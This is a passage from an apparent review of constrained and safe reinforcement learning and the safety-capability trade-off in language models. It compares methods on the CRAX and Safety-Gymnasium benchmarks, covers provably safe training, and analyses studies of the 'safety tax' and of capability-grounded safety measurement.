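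A multiplier can still help prove that a loss is unavoidable. For any λ of zero or more, no policy within the limit can score higher than the maximum of J − λ(J_C − B) over all policies, because a policy within the limit has nothing subtracted from its score. With λ = 0.5 this maximum is 92.5, so at least 7.5 points of the loss are unavoidable. But the maximum has to be exact. With λ = 1 it is 90, and if training found only 85, the engineers would wrongly conclude that at least 15 points were unavoidable.

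Showing that a loss is avoidable is much easier than showing that it is unavoidable. If the best unconstrained policy scores 100, finding one policy that meets the limit and scores 88 proves that the conflict between the task and the limit accounts for at most 12 points of any loss.

### Comparing methods on shared tasks

Ray, Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym in 2019, giving researchers a common set of simulated navigation tasks with separate rewards and costs. Safety-Gymnasium followed in 2023, and many researchers use it with OmniSafe, a library of ready-made algorithms. *SB-TRPO* (2025) describes Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which robots incur costs for touching or moving hazards, leaving safe regions or exceeding speed limits.

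Reward and cost are each misleading on their own for such tasks. According to *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a four-legged robot trained with PCPO walked backwards in one test. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sensibly compares reward only among methods that meet the cost limit.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that runs on graphics processors and is faster than the older Safety-Gymnasium. It has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. To check it against Safety-Gymnasium, Tomilin and colleagues used PPO-Lagrangian (PPO with a Lagrange multiplier) to train a four-legged robot under a speed limit, in CRAX and in Safety-Gymnasium with OmniSafe. In both, the robot reached a reward of about 3,000 and its cost oscillated around the limit of 25. Scores on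 the navigation tasks can't be compared between the two benchmarks because CRAX made those tasks harder.

They then trained seven safe methods and ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, for 500 million steps each, with ten runs per task. The limit was an expected cost of 25 per episode. The table gives the final reward on the easiest level, with the final cost in brackets. P3O raises a penalty while the policy is over the limit, and FOCOPS uses a trust region.

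| Task | PPO, no limit | PPO-Lagrangian | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal | 36.6 (100.4) | 34.3 (24.9) | 33.6 (25.2) | 37.2 (25.1) |
| Point robot, pushing | 64.5 (227.7) | 26.6 (17.6) | 47.7 (26.7) | 64.3 (24.4) |
| Point robot, circle | 127.0 (45.0) | 89.9 (25.3) | 96.7 (29.0) | 88.7 (32.5) |
| Robot arm, reaching | 205.9 (84.8) | 100.2 (23.9) | 98.6 (24.6) | 149.4 (24.6) |
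| Humanoid, speed limit | 5,376 (1,153) | 2,443 (12.0) | 1,626 (19.3) | 228 (3.1) |
| Humanoid, low ceiling | 5,230 (20.2) | 2,793 (6.4) | 2,329 (6.9) | 2,564 (6.4) |
| Walker, path with hazards | 8,262 (15.0) | 8,974 (16.6) | 9,137 (16.2) | 877 (6.2) |
| Six-legged robot, two feet raised | 16.8 (59.5) | 15.5 (9.6) | 16.6 (12.1) | 0.4 (1.6) |

The low-ceiling task comes close to isolating optimiser failure. PPO stayed within the limit without being trained to, which shows that a feasible policy can reach a reward of 5,230. PPO-Lagrangian earned about half as much under the same limit, and neither a real conflict between reward and the constraint nor a smaller safe set explains the gap. In a separate test on this task, a Lagrangian version of another algorithm, SAC, earned 4,988 within the limit.

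On the pushing task, the constraint seems to reduce PPO-Lagrangian's reward by almost 60%, but FOCOPS matched unconstrained PPO's reward at about a ninth of its cost. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered PPO's clipping parameter ε from 0.3 to 0.1 in later tuning runs, PPO-Lagrangian's reward rose to 81.2, above the unconstrained reward in the table, at a cost of 24.9. They did not retune ordinary PPO in the same way, so the comparison does not show how much the constraint reduces reward. Across the tuning runs, cost generally stayed near the limit for three of the four methods, while reward varied widely.

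In the speed-limit task, the robot earns reward for moving forward but incurs a cost whenever it goes too fast. No method that met the limit earned even half of PPO's reward.

Across all 24 combinations of task and level, PPO-Lagrangian met the limit in 23 but had the best safe reward in only two. P3O met the limit in 17 and had the best safe reward in eight. This count treats a cost of 25.1 and a cost of 1,153 as equal failures. The scores are also noisy. On average, the 95% confidence interval extended about 22% either side of the mean with five runs and about 40% with three. On the reaching task, Sauté RL with PPO scored 176.6 in the main comparison and 24.8 in the tuning runs, apparently with the same settings.

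Tomilin and colleagues also varied the limit for PPO-Lagrangian. Tightening it from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than relaxing it to 35 increased it. A multiplier that falls as the limit is relaxed would produce this pattern, but the rewards come from trained policies, not exact optima.

### Violations during training

Final scores omit what happened during training, so Tomilin and colleagues also measured how far, on average, four of the methods exceeded the cost limit while training on the easiest level. P3O learned fastest on average but had the largest overshoot on every task except the circle. On the humanoid speed-limit task, it exceeded the cost limit of 25 by an average of more than 25, although its final cost was 19.3. PPO-Lagrangian also exceeded the limit while training on that task but met it at the end. The PID version overshot less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where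 either exceeded the limit, even though the two usually finished with similar costs.

Every early collision counts when training on a real robot, though in simulation only the final figures may matter. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts violations throughout training and reports the point in the run by which 90% of them had occurred. Its algorithm violated safety much less often in the later stages. C-TRPO's results showed that a method can sometimes reduce violations during training with almost no loss of final reward.

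Some methods allow no violations at any stage if their model of the system is right. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) surveyed these methods and compared three kinds. Action replacement swaps an unsafe action for a random safe one or one from a backup controller, action projection swaps it for the nearest safe action, and action masking lets the policy choose only among safe actions. They trained five algorithms ten times each to balance a pendulum and to stabilise a simulated quadrotor moving in a plane. All the methods used the same precomputed set of safe states.

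In Krasowski and colleagues' quadrotor experiments, the provably safe versions of the algorithms had no violations during training, while the unconstrained versions had some even after their performance had levelled off. Action replacement had the highest average reward. When the researchers also subtracted a penalty for each correction, both replacement and projection had higher rewards than the average of the unconstrained algorithms. Safe training converged at least as fast as unconstrained training and began with higher rewards, probably because the policy had fewer actions to explore.

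Details of training affected performance even when the safe set was fixed. In 30 test episodes on the pendulum, the discrete version of PPO with projection averaged a reward of −0.15 if it had learned from its own proposed actions, and −0.52 if it had learned from the corrected actions as though it had chosen them. Because the safe set was the same, this difference is a failure of the optimiser. The safeguard-placement study described earlier also found large differences between equally safe versions.

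Safety constraints conflict little with the goals of these tasks. A quadrotor that leaves its safe region also fails to stabilise, so the constraint mostly rules out actions that are bad for the task as well. Krasowski and colleagues point out that safety and performance do conflict for a car, since driving faster gets it to its destination sooner but makes collisions harder to avoid. They also warn that a car whose safe set is too conservative might stay parked at the side of the road.

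### The safety tax on reasoning models

Language models can lose ability when developers train them to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They trained three 32-billion-parameter models, each for five passes on 1,000 safety examples. One dataset, DirectRefusal, pairs harmful questions with a short, fixed thought and a refusal. The other, SafeChain, contains long chains of thought.

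They measured accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and used an automated judge to find what share of the answers to 1,000 harmful prompts were harmful. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of harmful answers.

| Model | Before safety training | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6%, 60.4% | 35.4%, 0.8% | 51.5%, 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6%, 50.7% | 40.4%, 6.3% | 54.5%, 42.1% |
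| LIMO-32B | 49.5%, 29.5% | 34.8%, 1.2% | 41.4%, 30.5% |

Safety training with DirectRefusal lowered s1.1-32B's average accuracy on GPQA and two mathematics tests from 63.4% to 32.5%. The original model, before any reasoning training, had scored 40.8%, so the safety training removed more accuracy than the reasoning training had added.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when developers train for reasoning first and safety second, but their figures do not show that the two goals conflict. With SafeChain, LIMO-32B lost 8 points of accuracy and gave harmful answers slightly more often. One policy could in principle both refuse harmful requests and solve physics problems, because these are responses to different prompts. Conflict should arise mainly where the same question has both a legitimate and a dangerous use.

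Part of the loss may come from the form of the examples, since a model trained on 1,000 short, identical thoughts may start to think too briefly about everything. Developers could test this by training the same model on harmless questions with equally short thoughts. If accuracy fell as much, the refusals would not be the cause. The DeepSeek model lost only 1 point with SafeChain, and its safety improved the least among the models that improved at all. Huang and colleagues suggest that the loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had generated the SafeChain examples.

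Later researchers have tried to reduce the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a finding that shorter chains of thought can better balance safety and reasoning, so brevity alone may not explain DirectRefusal's poor results. It also describes a method that freezes the weights most important for reasoning during safety training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as an inevitable loss of general performance and reports that mitigation methods reduce it to a slight loss.

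*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if performance stays the same or improves. Its method trains on moderately difficult examples, using rewards that a program can check, and aims to add safety without reducing ability. The definition is useful for comparing methods, but it doesn't separate losses caused by a real conflict between safety and reasoning from losses caused by faults in the training procedure.

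### Measuring safety relative to capability

A broken language model cannot give dangerous instructions, so a safety score means little without a measure of ability. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should fine-tune a model to do its intended task well before comparing its safety with that of other models. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models with LoRA on five datasets and tested them with 1,840 unsafe prompts.

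Some of the models learned to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter and then replied to the unsafe prompts the same way. Llama Guard, the automated judge, classed many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. For Qwen-3-4B trained on school science questions, the measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7%, but part of this increase reflected lost ability rather than lost safety. A better judge would class the single letters as harmless, and so give an excellent safety score to a model that can no longer hold a conversation. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the coherence of the replies as well.

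The results also depend on when safety is measured. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first one or two passes through the data, then less common, while task accuracy kept rising. A researcher who stops after one pass could therefore report a loss of safety in a model that no developer would use. The choice of prompts can also reverse the result. After mathematics training, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on one set of prompts and less safe on another.

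They then compared ordinary LoRA with SafeLoRA, which projects updates after fine-tuning. They chose the most accurate version of each model for LoRA, and both the most accurate and the safest for SafeLoRA. The table gives four of the 16 comparisons, with accuracy followed by harmful answers.

| Model and task | LoRA | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 68.5%, 6.9% | 67.8%, 3.2% | 49.7%, 2.5% |
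| Llama-3.2-1B, science | 55.4%, 10.8% | 47.4%, 8.3% | 46.3%, 6.0% |
| Qwen-3-4B, mathematics | 72.8%, 8.5% | 79.1%, 6.9% | 78.1%, 6.6% |
| Qwen-3-8B, science | 77.7%, 5.7% | 75.9%, 9.7% | 67.8%, 6.6% |

On mathematics, SafeLoRA lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by either 0.7 or 18.7 points, depending on the version, although the two versions' rates of harmful answers differed by less than one point. It made Qwen-3-4B safer and more accurate on mathematics, but made Qwen-3-8B less safe and less accurate on science. The safest versions may look slightly better than they are because the same prompts were used to select and score them.

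### Whether the trade-offs are inherent

The case for an inherent trade-off between safety and reward is clearest when the constraint forbids something that earns reward. *CAPSULE* (2026) calls the trade-off in its robot tasks inherent, and notes that a Lagrangian version of TRPO earned more reward than the paper's own method on a hopping task because it broke the constraints. Tomilin and colleagues designed their tasks so that high reward usually brings higher constraint cost. But an unsafe policy's higher reward does not show how much reward a safe policy has to give up. Showing that would require the best safe policy or a valid upper bound on its reward.

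Many reported losses have shrunk or disappeared when researchers changed the method and kept the limit. On the circle task in CRAX, the three safe methods in the table earned 24% to 30% less reward than PPO. CRPO earned only 10% less and met the limit. It improves reward when the policy is within the limit and reduces the constraint cost when it is not. On the hardest version of the walker task, training directly produced policies that left much of the safety budget unused. Starting from an unconstrained policy or from easier levels gave better results.

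Constraints can also improve task performance by keeping training stable. TROLL's trust region, for example, improved accuracy on mathematics and programming. A constraint cannot raise the best achievable score, but ordinary training rarely reaches that score, so a constrained policy can still score higher than an unconstrained one in practice.

In the hardest version of the six-legged task, the robot has to walk on its two middle feet. Every method that met the limit earned a reward of 0.1 or less, while unconstrained PPO earned 15.6. It is unclear whether this robot has no gait that meets the limit or the algorithms failed to find one. A single successful walk within the limit would show that such a gait exists, but ruling it out would take a proof that covers every policy.
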